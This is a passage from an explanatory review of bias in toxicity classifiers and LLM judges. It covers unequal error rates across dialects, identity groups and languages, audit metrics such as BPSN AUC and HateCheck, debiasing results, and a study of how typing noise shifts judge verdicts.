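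Sensitivity can differ this much when people attack one group with slurs and another with insinuation. Implicit hate speech demeans a group without using slurs or threats, for instance by claiming that a person's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that five commercial moderation services all missed implicit hate too often, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. For the same reason, if an intervention removes slurs from a model's output but leaves the hostility, the measured rate will fall even though the model demeans the group as often as before.

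The services also flagged too much harmless content about LGBTQIA+ people, so one group can suffer from both kinds of error at once. These errors may cancel out in the measured rate. With a true rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, the measured rate is also 10%, although the classifier has missed half the abuse and half its flags are wrong. If an intervention then reduces the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 6%. The classifier would therefore pass a check that compares only overall rates before the intervention, but fail afterwards.

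Tonneau and colleagues examined the hateful tweets that the best classifier for each language or country failed to rank in its top 1%. Hate aimed at political groups was over-represented among these misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender-based hate in 7. Hate based on religion or race was usually under-represented. The samples each contained 31 to 430 hateful tweets, so the result for any one country is uncertain. But the pattern suggests that a study comparing abuse of women with abuse of a religious minority would understate the abuse of women.

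### Where unequal errors come from

A classifier learns whatever features help predict the labels in its training data, including features that have nothing to do with toxicity. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) traces some of Perspective's false positives to words such as "gay" and "woman", which often appeared in disrespectful comments in its training data. Suppose 40% of the training comments containing "gay" are toxic, against 8% of the others. Treating the word as a sign of toxicity then reduces errors in training. If a language model then writes mostly harmless sentences about gay people, the same association causes false positives, mainly for that group.

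Gaps in the training data can have the opposite effect. In the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied, classifiers did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets resembled those in real life (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. Language coverage also matters. Hartmann and colleagues' review of Perspective cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

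Dialect causes classifier errors partly because the training labels are doubtful. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English and whether annotators had labelled it toxic. To see how much the labels contributed to the errors, they had the language model GPT-3 rewrite the tweets labelled toxic in White-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the label of the original. They changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets this way. A classifier trained on the new labels had a false positive rate of 12.7% on African American English, down from 16.8%.

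Zhou and colleagues present this as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, since GPT-3's training data probably contained little of the dialect. Three of them checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84%. The false positive rates are also uncertain, because the same annotators labelled the test tweets. If an annotator wrongly labelled a harmless tweet toxic, flagging it counts as correct, so the true false positive rate may be higher than either figure.

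Annotators make some of these mistakes because they see a text without knowing who wrote it or to whom. Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Fairly Accurate*, explain that annotators can then label a derogatory term used casually between friends as hate speech, and that a classifier trained on that label repeats the error. They cite an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when told the writer's likely dialect or race.

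Even an ordinary word can cause differential error if it is more common in one of the sets of texts being compared. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that human raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word such as "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. People use "you" more often when replying to someone, so false positives were more common deeper in reply chains. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply when measured with Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points when measured with the human labels.

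To test whether the word "you" was causing the distortion, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" throughout a sample of the comments and had Haiku label them again. This removed two-thirds of the distortion. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply was answering made the distortion larger, so adding context does not always fix an error that seems to come from missing context. The experiment was about conversations, not social groups, but the same mechanism would apply to groups. If a language model addressed the reader directly more often when writing for one group, a judge with this bias would rate it as ruder to that group.

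### When a second classifier guesses the group

The analysis so far assumes that researchers know which group each text belongs to. They do when they write the group into the prompt. But when they study tweets or users, they often rely on another classifier to infer a writer's dialect, gender or race, and its errors put some writers in the wrong group.

The most accurate group classifier does not necessarily give the best estimate of bias, as Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*. They trained a model to predict whether people had high incomes and measured its bias as the difference between men and women in the share of actual high earners it identified. The true gap was 11.5 percentage points. They then estimated the gap again, replacing people's recorded gender with the gender inferred by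 each of seven classifiers. The most accurate classifier, with 84.5% accuracy, gave an estimate of 12.4 points. Another, with 83.8% accuracy, gave 20.5 points. The least accurate, with 82.7% accuracy, gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points.

Awasthi and colleagues also analyse a simplified case. Its main assumption is that, among people with the same true outcome and the same true group, the group classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the predictions of the model under study. Mixing the groups then makes the estimated gap too small. Let g₁ and g₂ be the shares of each group that the group classifier misplaces, counting only people with the outcome of interest. If both groups contain equally many such people,

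estimated gap = true gap × |1 − g₁ − g₂| / (1 − (g₁ − g₂)²)

If the classifier puts 20% of each group in the other group, the estimated gap is 60% of the true gap. If it makes the same number of mistakes but misplaces 40% of one group and nobody in the other, the estimate is 71% of the true gap. The second estimate is closer because one of the inferred groups now contains only real members, so its measured rate is correct. In this model, a given number of mistakes distorts the estimate least when they are distributed as unevenly as possible between the groups.

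However, the analysis does not explain the income results. Under its assumption, an estimate can never exceed the true gap, but six of the seven estimates did. Awasthi and colleagues confirmed that the assumption fails on the income data, where correcting the estimate by reversing the formula made it less accurate. On data about footballers, where they inferred nationality from names alone and the assumption held, the correction cut the average error from 8.3 to 4.6 percentage points. They also construct a case where the assumption fails and the true gap is zero, but the most accurate possible group classifier produces the largest possible estimate of the gap.

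Studies of dialect and toxicity probably violate the assumption, because both classifiers rely on the same words. A tweet full of features of African American English is more likely to get both the right dialect label and a false toxicity flag. A Black writer's tweet without those features may end up in the comparison group. The measured gap would then overstate how often the toxicity classifier wrongly flags Black writers in general, but would be fairly accurate for tweets with strong dialect features.

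Zhou and colleagues could compare the two groupings because they also scored tweets by people who had reported their own race. Their original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the researchers assumed that both groups wrote toxic tweets equally often. Under that assumption, the whole gap of 5.4 points is due to classifier error. One method of filtering the training data lowered the false positive rate on tweets in the inferred dialect from 16.8% to 13.7%, but the gap between African American and white authors barely fell, from 5.4 points to 5.3.

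## Ways to audit a classifier for bias

Unequal errors distort a fairness result by an amount that depends on how much the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate differ between groups. Researchers measure those differences by auditing the classifier, which means running it on texts likely to expose its errors. Audit methods differ mainly in where the texts come from and how the auditor decides which are toxic.

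### Identity words in templates

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", because the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. To measure this bias, the researchers wrote toxic and harmless templates and inserted about 50 identity terms into each. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless with any term, and "I hate all [term]" is toxic. This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic, without anyone having to label them individually.

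The auditor sets a threshold and calculates error rates for the sentences containing each term t. Let FPR be the false positive rate over all the sentences and FPRₜ the rate for sentences with term t. Let FNR and FNRₜ be the matching false negative rates, meaning the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses. Two sums then measure how unequal the errors are:

False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

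False negative equality difference = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

Suppose there are three terms, with false positive rates of 2%, 4% and 12%. The overall rate is 6%, so the first sum is 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 percentage points. A classifier with a rate of 6% for every term would make as many false positives, but its sum would be zero. The sums grow with the number of terms, so auditors can only use them to compare classifiers tested on the same list.

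Dixon and colleagues then tried to repair the classifier by adding 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages to its training data, all containing terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. The false positive sum fell by 29%. When they added the same number of random passages instead, it rose by 5%. AUC, a common measure of overall quality, barely changed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ordinary comments, AUC was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have missed both the bias and the repair.

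Only the identity term changes within a template, so any difference in scores must come from how the classifier treats that term. But people rarely write such simple sentences, and the test covers only the words on the list. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) applies the same idea to real sentences from four genres of English text. It swaps one person's name for another and measures how much the toxicity score changes. This method needs no toxicity labels, but it assumes that the name doesn't affect how toxic the sentence is. That is reasonable for two ordinary first names but not always for two famous people, because a sentence admiring a dictator may be more toxic than the same sentence about a novelist.

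### Biases that overall AUC hides

Overall AUC can hide a bias against a group because most pairs of texts have nothing to do with that group. Suppose a test set contains 1,100 texts with these invented scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Texts about the group | 20 texts, all scoring 0.8 | 10 texts, all scoring 0.9 |
| Other texts | 980 texts, all scoring 0.1 | 90 texts, all scoring 0.7 |

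There are 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 ways to pair a harmless text with a toxic one. The classifier puts only 20 × 90 = 1,800 of these pairs in the wrong order, so its AUC is 0.982. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, it flags every harmless text about the group and no other harmless text. Calculating AUC only on texts about the group doesn't reveal the problem either, because the toxic ones all score higher than the harmless ones.

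To catch such cases, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compare texts about the group with the rest of the data, which they call the background:

| Metric | Toxic texts come from | Harmless texts come from | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | 1 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | 0 |
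| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | 1 |

A low BPSN AUC means that the classifier tends to produce false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC means that it tends to miss abuse of the group. Borkan and colleagues tested the first version of Perspective's toxicity model on template sentences. For "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 but the BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic background sentence more often than not. The BPSN AUC was 0.91 in a later version, which Jigsaw trained using the repair by Dixon and colleagues.

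AUC registers a bias only if it puts texts in the wrong order. Scores for a group can also shift upwards without overtaking those of toxic texts, so Borkan and colleagues added a metric for the shift itself:

Negative average equality gap = ½ − P(s₀ > s₁)

Here s₀ is the score of a random harmless background text and s₁ is the score of a random harmless text about the group. The gap is 0 if neither tends to be higher, and 0.5 if the group's text always scores higher. For "bisexual", the later version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 but a gap of 0.41, so a harmless sentence with the word outscored a harmless background sentence about 91% of the time. A shift like this can distort the results of the many fairness studies that average the raw scores or use a threshold of 0.5 by convention, though it may not matter to a moderator who can choose a suitable threshold.

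The same metrics work on real comments. Borkan and colleagues released 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels, and had people label the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. They found more bias on these comments than on the templates, mostly affecting groups that people often attack online, such as Black, gay and Jewish people. The repair clearly helped with comments of under 100 characters, where the original bias was largest, but had much less effect across all comments. So an audit result may not hold for texts of another length or kind. This matters for language models because their continuations in the standard protocol are at most 20 tokens long, and so often fall in the range where the bias was worst.

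Borkan and colleagues state that their metrics assume reliable labels and can miss subtler biases. For example, none of the metrics changes if a group's scores are more spread out than the background's but have the same average and don't overlap with the wrong class. AUC is also not enough to correct a measured rate, which requires the sensitivity and specificity at the study's threshold.

### Functional test suites

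A functional test suite is a set of short texts written to test specific abilities. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes the best-known one for hate speech, HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021). HateCheck includes hateful sentences and harmless ones that look similar. Some of the harmless sentences use slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, as in "We fought hard for queer rights". Others negate a hateful statement or are counterspeech, which quotes or refers to hate to oppose it.

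Röttger and colleagues tested two language models trained to detect hate speech and two commercial moderation services. The four systems judged only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs correctly but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. A good score on a test suite may be a poor guide to performance on real text, since the classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained wrongly flagged most harmless tweets with swear words. The comparison is only suggestive because the classifiers differ, but a suite's tidy sentences are probably easier to classify than tweets.

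Counterspeech is a useful test of whether a classifier looks beyond individual words. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, took 140 HateCheck sentences that call a group something like "disgusting" and 140 that tell people to stop saying such things. They measured three classifiers' accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1 and averaged the results. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, this average works out as

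average accuracy = ½ + ½ × (mean score of hateful sentences − mean score of harmless sentences)

The averages were 0.60, 0.59 and 0.50. Even the best of the three therefore scored hateful sentences only about 0.2 higher than sentences opposing hate, and the worst scored both kinds about the same.

Sabadin and colleagues ran five systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The results for English and for Hindi written in the Latin alphabet were as follows:

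| System | Harmless flagged, English | Hate missed, English | Harmless flagged, Hindi | Hate missed, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 53% | 61% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 58% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% | 23% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 9% | 20% | 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 57% | 40% |

The "hate missed" columns cover only implicit hate, without slurs or swearing. Four of the five systems flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more hate in Hindi than in almost any other. An audit that reported only false positives would have made it look as if these systems treated Hindi speakers best. The last three systems are guard models, built to check requests to a chatbot, so the test puts them at a disadvantage. Sabadin and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject,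 since all three researchers are connected with a company that develops abuse detection.

An audit with a small test suite can find differences that don't exist. If a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and the auditor tests 100 sentences in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average, just by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that detecting one language with an error rate 5 points above the others takes about 800 sentences per language. Sentences from the same template also tend to produce the same error, so 140 sentences built from 20 templates contain less information than 140 independent ones. The same calculations apply to audits that compare identity groups.

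A test suite shows which mistakes a classifier makes, but not how often they occur in practice. If a classifier flags 60% of counterspeech, this adds 6 percentage points to its false positive rate when a tenth of harmless texts are counterspeech, and almost nothing when counterspeech is rare. A study of a language model's output therefore can't use the classifier's failure rates on a test suite as its false positive rate.

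### Comparing dialects

To audit a classifier for dialect bias, researchers collect tweets, estimate each tweet's dialect with a statistical model and compare how often the classifier flags tweets in each dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers on widely used hate speech datasets. These classifiers labelled tweets in African American English, and tweets by self-identified African Americans, as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. According to Sabadin and colleagues, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five datasets.

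A classifier might flag one sample of tweets more often because the samples differ in content as well as dialect. People who write in different dialects may also write about different things, and the model that estimates dialect relies on word choice. If one sample really contained more abuse, an unbiased classifier would flag more of it. Comparing false positive rates instead of flagging rates avoids this problem in principle, since it uses only harmless tweets, but there may be too few of these. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, point out that annotators had labelled 98% of the tweets in African American English in one popular dataset as toxic, partly because the dataset's creators had searched for tweets containing words from a database of hate speech. Of the 502 tweets in the dialect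 that Halevy and colleagues set aside for testing, only about 13 had a harmless label, so flagging one more would raise the false positive rate by nearly 8 percentage points.

Sap and colleagues avoided the objection by telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect, which made them less likely to call it offensive. The text was the same either way, so its content can't explain the change. This is good evidence that some of the bias enters through the labels. The labels given with the dialect information aren't necessarily correct, though, because some annotators may just have become more reluctant to criticise a Black writer.

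An auditor can test a classifier with matched pairs by writing each message in both dialects and comparing the two scores. The topic and meaning are meant to stay the same. Zhou and colleagues made such pairs with GPT-3, but recommend that people write them in future. Even a good translation may change more than the dialect. In one of their pairs, the original tweet uses a swear word in an idiom that means "like", and the rewritten tweet just has "like". If a classifier scores the original higher, the swear word may be the reason, not the grammar, and the auditor has to decide whether that swear word is part of the dialect.

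### Translating the same text

Translation tests extend matched pairs to whole languages. Nogara and colleagues used one to show that Perspective would flag four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Lee reports in *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool* that the German versions scored only 8.5% higher on average, which could still cause that difference at Perspective's default threshold. Few tweets score near the threshold, so pushing even a small number over it can multiply the number flagged.

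To find the cause, the researchers tested whether German words such as "die", which means "the", raised the scores because they look like unpleasant English words, but no specific word did. Letters such as "ä" and "ö" could also have raised the scores, but text in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, whose scripts are much further from English, did not get unusually high scores. The cause remains unknown, so researchers can't predict which other texts the bias affects.

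A translation test assumes that both versions are equally toxic. Translation software may soften an insult, which would lower the English score even if the classifier were unbiased. Translating English tweets into German as well would help distinguish softening from bias. Softening should lower the score of whichever version is the translation, whereas a bias against German should raise the German score in both directions. Sabadin and colleagues object more broadly that translated text differs from how people in a community write. They want native speakers to write or check the test texts, which costs more and makes it harder to keep the content the same across languages.

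### Testing how the classifier reaches its score

Some audits examine why a classifier gives the scores it does, because two classifiers can give the same scores for different reasons. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) tested whether a Detoxify model uses sentiment in the same way for every group. The model's developers had already trained it to do well on a mix of overall and group-specific AUCs.

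The classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, its representation r, and then computes a toxicity score h(r). To find the direction that corresponds to negative sentiment, the researchers filled the template "They are [adjective]" with 100 negative adjectives and averaged the representations of 50 of these sentences to get a vector v. They then took 1,000 random tweets and worked out whether each tweet's toxicity score would rise if its representation moved slightly in that direction:

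concept score = share of tweets for which ∇h(r) · v > 0

The gradient ∇h(r) points in the direction in which the toxicity score rises fastest. They repeated this with 100 such vectors and averaged the results.

The concept score was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for neutral and positive ones, roughly as one would hope. This pattern did not hold when the name of a group replaced "They". For gay people, Black people and Muslims, even positive adjectives tended to raise the toxicity score, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a text would make the classifier more likely to treat it as toxic. For disabled people, even very negative adjectives did not raise the score. Training the model on AUC metrics had not prevented either problem.

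This kind of test doesn't require texts labeled as toxic or harmless. Such labels would be of little use anyway, because "They are terrible" could be an attack on immigrants or a complaint about computers. Instead, the auditor has to decide in advance what should affect the score. People can easily agree that praise shouldn't make a text look toxic, but it is harder to say how much an angry word should affect the score.

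The test has other limitations. It requires access to the classifier's internals, which rules out Perspective and most commercial services, and the study covered only one sentence pattern. The concept score measures how often an effect occurs but not how large it is, though Nejadgholi and colleagues added a measure of size in their 2023 study. Because the result is not an error rate, researchers can use it to recognize that a comparison between groups is unsafe, but not to correct the comparison.

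### Auditing a closed system with few queries

Auditors of commercial systems usually have to pay for each text they submit. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number of texts by choosing the most informative ones. Their auditor starts with a pool of texts whose labels and groups are known, and sends a small sample to the system. The auditor then trains two small stand-in models. Both must reproduce the scores collected so far to within a set tolerance, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other as small as possible. The system's true gap should lie between the gaps of the two stand-ins. The auditor submits the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains the stand-ins with the new scores, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

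They compared this with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random in fixed proportions from each group. One test used news comments and a hate speech classifier that they had deliberately biased. The other used GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's occupations from short biographies, and compared men with women. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error fell below a target:

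| Test | Target error | Active selection | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| News comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |

The saving was largest for the biased classifier, whose true gap of about 0.14 was also the easiest to detect. GPT-4.1-mini's true gaps were only 0.02 to 0.045, so with an error of 0.02 an auditor might not be able to tell which gender the smallest gaps favoured. The method saves only queries. It still needs a label and a group for every text in the pool, and each pool held around 50,000.

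The choice of metric may be a bigger weakness. Hartmann and colleagues estimate the difference between two groups' AUCs, each calculated within its own group. In the invented example with 1,100 texts, both AUCs are 1, so the audit would find no gap, even though the classifier flags every harmless text about one group. Dixon and colleagues had warned about this using simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The classifier scored comments with "short" much too high, yet the AUC within each group was 0.93. The gap in false positive rates at the study's threshold would be more useful for a fairness study, and Hartmann and colleagues say their approach could be extended to other metrics.

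Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, estimate a quantity that doesn't depend on labels at all. With h(X) as the system's output for an input X, they look for the largest gap between any two groups i and j:

largest gap = maxᵢ,ⱼ (E[h(X) | group i] − E[h(X) | group j])

A company may detect an audit and change its answers to conceal a bias. One version of an auditing method tolerates this as long as the company corrupts each answer with probability below one half. But even a precise estimate of the gap between groups combines the classifier's bias with any real difference between the groups' texts.

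### Where the trusted labels come from

To find a classifier's false positives, an auditor needs to know which texts are harmless. That normally means asking human annotators, who may have the same biases as the people who labelled the training data. Checking those annotators would take another set of trusted labels, which could be biased too.

Suppose an audit uses 1,000 tweets in African American English, of which 50 are toxic. The annotators label those 50 as toxic, along with 100 harmless tweets. A classifier that has learned the same bias flags all 150. The audit measures a false positive rate of 0% and a sensitivity of 100%, but the classifier actually flags 100 of the 950 harmless tweets, or 10.5%. If a developer then fixes the classifier so that it flags only the 50 toxic tweets, its measured sensitivity drops to 33%, so it scores worse than the biased version.

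Auditors can also choose annotators more carefully. Zhou and colleagues recommend speakers of African American English or experts on the dialect. Reporting separate error rates for each group of annotators shows where the groups disagree, but it requires several times as many ratings and may not give a single answer. Even annotators who know the language well can disagree. When native speakers of French checked HateCheck's French sentences, they labelled as hateful 55% of the harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, contradicting the native-speaking experts who had written or approved them.

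Templates need no annotators because the label is fixed in advance, but their sentences are simple and artificial. With matched pairs, the auditor only has to know that two texts are equally toxic, not whether they are toxic. But someone still has to judge that the texts are equivalent, and many texts have no natural counterpart. Zhou and colleagues note that replacing a minority group with a majority group can change what a sentence means. Pairs also can't be used to count false positives and false negatives. If one version scores 0.8 and the other 0.3, the classifier is inconsistent, but the scores alone don't show which of them is wrong.

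Halevy and colleagues propose a metric that ignores the annotators' labels altogether. It is a ratio known as disparate impact:

disparate impact = share of tweets flagged in African American English / share of tweets flagged in standard American English

They report that values between 0.8 and 1.2 normally count as fair. The ratio is easy to calculate, but using it means assuming that both samples contain the same share of toxic text, instead of assuming that the labels are right. If 6% of one sample and 3% of the other were toxic, a perfect classifier would have a ratio of 2 and fail the test.

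These methods still need human judgement, but they rely on different judgements, so their results support each other when they agree. The evidence for dialect bias in toxicity classifiers is strong partly because comparisons of flagging rates and the experiment with annotators both suggest it, and an error in one wouldn't explain the result of the other. The evidence on the size of the bias is weaker, because the error rates that a researcher needs to correct a fairness result can only come from labelled texts, and biased labels distort those rates.

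### What debiasing has achieved

The quality of the labels also limits attempts to repair a classifier. Zhou and colleagues compared several automated methods with changing the labels. One method trains the classifier alongside a simple helper model whose only input is the dialect, so that the classifier learns to rely on other features. Two others train the classifier on a third of the data. AFLite discards tweets that are easy for simple classifiers to label, and DataMaps-Hard keeps those that are hardest for a model to learn. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier on a random third. The relabelled version, described earlier, relied on GPT-3's rewrites of the tweets.

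| Training method | False positive rate, African American English | Gap in flagging between African American and white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Helper model for dialect | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 5.0 points |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 4.3 points |
| DataMaps-Hard | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Relabelling did best on both measures and closed about a third of the gap between authors. AFLite was the only automated method that reduced that gap clearly more than training on a random third of the data did, but it left the false positive rate unchanged. Removing the bias after training on biased labels seems harder than correcting the labels first.

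Relabelling lowered the classifier's F1 score from 92.3% to 91.6%. Some of the drop may come from correct predictions that were scored as errors, because the test labels carry the same bias. The classifier may also miss more abuse than before. Relabelling only changed labels from toxic to harmless, and the researchers disagreed with about one in six of the changes they checked, so some abusive tweets were probably labelled harmless in the training data. The false positive rate and the flagging gap would both improve even if the classifier had simply become too lenient towards tweets in African American English. Sabadin and colleagues therefore recommend treating a fix for a community's false positives as unfinished until someone has measured how well the classifier still detects abuse aimed at that community.

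## Language models as judges of bias

Researchers can change what an LLM judge measures by editing its prompt, whereas changing what a toxicity classifier measures requires relabeling texts and retraining it. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) gave three small language models a rubric that runs from 1, for neutral or factual statements, to 5, for threats and severe hate speech. In the same prompt, they asked whether the target was nobody in particular, one person, a group, or people who belong to several groups at once.

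Guard models combine a prompt with specialised training. *Opir* (2026) explains that Meta built the first Llama Guard by training a general language model on safety data in six categories of harm. Llama Guard labels each text as safe or unsafe. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), Llama Guard 4 also names a category of harm from a list by the non-profit MLCommons.

### What a prompt improves and what it moves elsewhere

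Anyone can read the definition of harm in a published judge prompt and object to it. Perspective's annotators, by contrast, worked from one definition of toxicity while its users read another. A prompt can also cover harms that toxicity scores leave out, such as stereotypes, and include the conversation around a text. That context should help a judge tell counterspeech from hate, but in Yue and Vance's study of news comments, extra context made the distortion worse.

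The drawback, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, is that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and researchers track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. Prompts can also introduce errors. In the rubric by Faisal and colleagues, a score of 4 covers both explicit hate speech and "strong language", so a judge that followed it exactly could score friendly swearing as high as a hateful slur. The judge must also report how much dialect affected its verdict, although it is given only one version of each statement and has nothing to compare it with.

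Small changes to the prompt can also affect a judge's scores. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 12 models with three styles of prompt on four qualities of counterspeech. No style consistently brought the scores closer to human ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the lowest agreement, because many models then gave every text the same score. With such a judge, any two groups would appear to have perfect parity. Some models ranked the texts in partly the same order as people did (a correlation of up to 0.43), but average agreement on the scores themselves was close to zero. A rate calculated at a fixed threshold could therefore be badly wrong even if the ranking was reasonable.

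The model behind the prompt can also change. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has a single "latest" version, which the company can replace at any time. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep, and publishing the judge's settings and system prompt. Researchers with the model, settings and prompt could repeat a measurement years later, which won't be possible with Perspective.

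### How typing errors can look like bias

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether surface noise, such as typing errors, changes a judge's verdicts. Its benchmark, FABLE, uses 42 questions that invite a stereotype. For example, one question describes two employees working a double shift, says that one is exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked the stamina. Combining each question with 91 pairs of names gave 3,822 items across seven categories, including religion, disability and gender.

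Llama-3.1-8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, wrote a response to each item. Four judges decided whether each response supported the first person, the second person or neither. The study counts a verdict for either person as a finding of bias, and "neither" as neutral.

The researchers then added five kinds of noise to the responses:

- **Typos:** wrong, swapped or missing letters.
- **Informal spelling:** "u" for "you", stretched vowels, and endings such as "lol".
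- **Punctuation:** missing punctuation marks and capitals.
- **Colloquial:** informal spelling with particles such as "lah" and "yaar", from Singaporean and Indian English, in place of "lol".
- **Combined:** informal spelling, typos and missing punctuation together.

They tried five intensities of each and consider 0.3 the most realistic. For typos, this means that each word of three or more letters has a 30% chance of containing an error. None of the rules adds, removes or reorders content words, so the verdicts should stay the same. The table shows how many changed at that intensity:

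| Noise | Gemma-4-12B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Typos | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Informal | 1.2% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Colloquial | 1.4% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 12.0% |
| Combined | 1.8% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 12.3% |

For the two weaker judges, far more verdicts changed from neutral to biased than from biased to neutral:

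| Judge | Typos: neutral to biased | Typos: biased to neutral | Combined: neutral to biased | Combined: biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |

With typos, Llama changed 120 neutral verdicts for every biased one. That exact ratio depends on just two verdicts, but the imbalance remained when the researchers repeated the combined test with three other random selections of errors, which gave ratios between 68 and 96 to 1. Llama had more neutral verdicts than biased ones before the errors were added, but this explains little of the imbalance, since typos changed about 11% of its neutral verdicts and 0.1% of its biased ones.

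Ryu and colleagues suggest that a model can judge a response biased from a single surviving fragment, whereas a neutral verdict depends on the whole response. Llama's results may also have a simpler cause, which is that noise strengthened a tendency to pick the second option. Of its 288 new findings of bias under combined noise, 258 were for the second person, whom it had already chosen twice as often as the first on clean text. Swapping the names would test this explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3's new findings were much more evenly split, at 72 and 106.

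Combined noise raised the share of responses that Llama judged biased by 7.5 percentage points, although their content had not changed. With GPT-5.4, the share fell by 0.3 points. If a chatbot copied the informal spelling of one group of users, a study with Llama as the judge could find more bias towards that group even if there was none. Across the four judges, combined noise changed 10.2% of neutral verdicts about religion to biased, compared with 4.2% of those about gender.

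The study measures whether verdicts are stable, not whether they are correct. It compares each judge's verdicts on the noisy text with the same judge's verdicts on the clean text, so a judge that was always wrong would look perfectly robust. Ryu and colleagues did not check whether a new verdict matched the stereotype, or whether human readers understood the noisy responses the same way as the clean ones. All the responses came from one model, so the rates could differ for other text.

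### Dialects and less widely used languages

The colloquial noise in FABLE leaves grammar alone, so it doesn't show how judges handle a real dialect. Faisal and colleagues came closer by using translation software and rules to turn statements with human toxicity ratings into 60 language varieties. Their three judges agreed with the human ratings only about 49% of the time. Their average "dialectal consistency" was 96%, which sounds much better, but the formula is

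dialectal consistency = 1 − average |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on the dialect|

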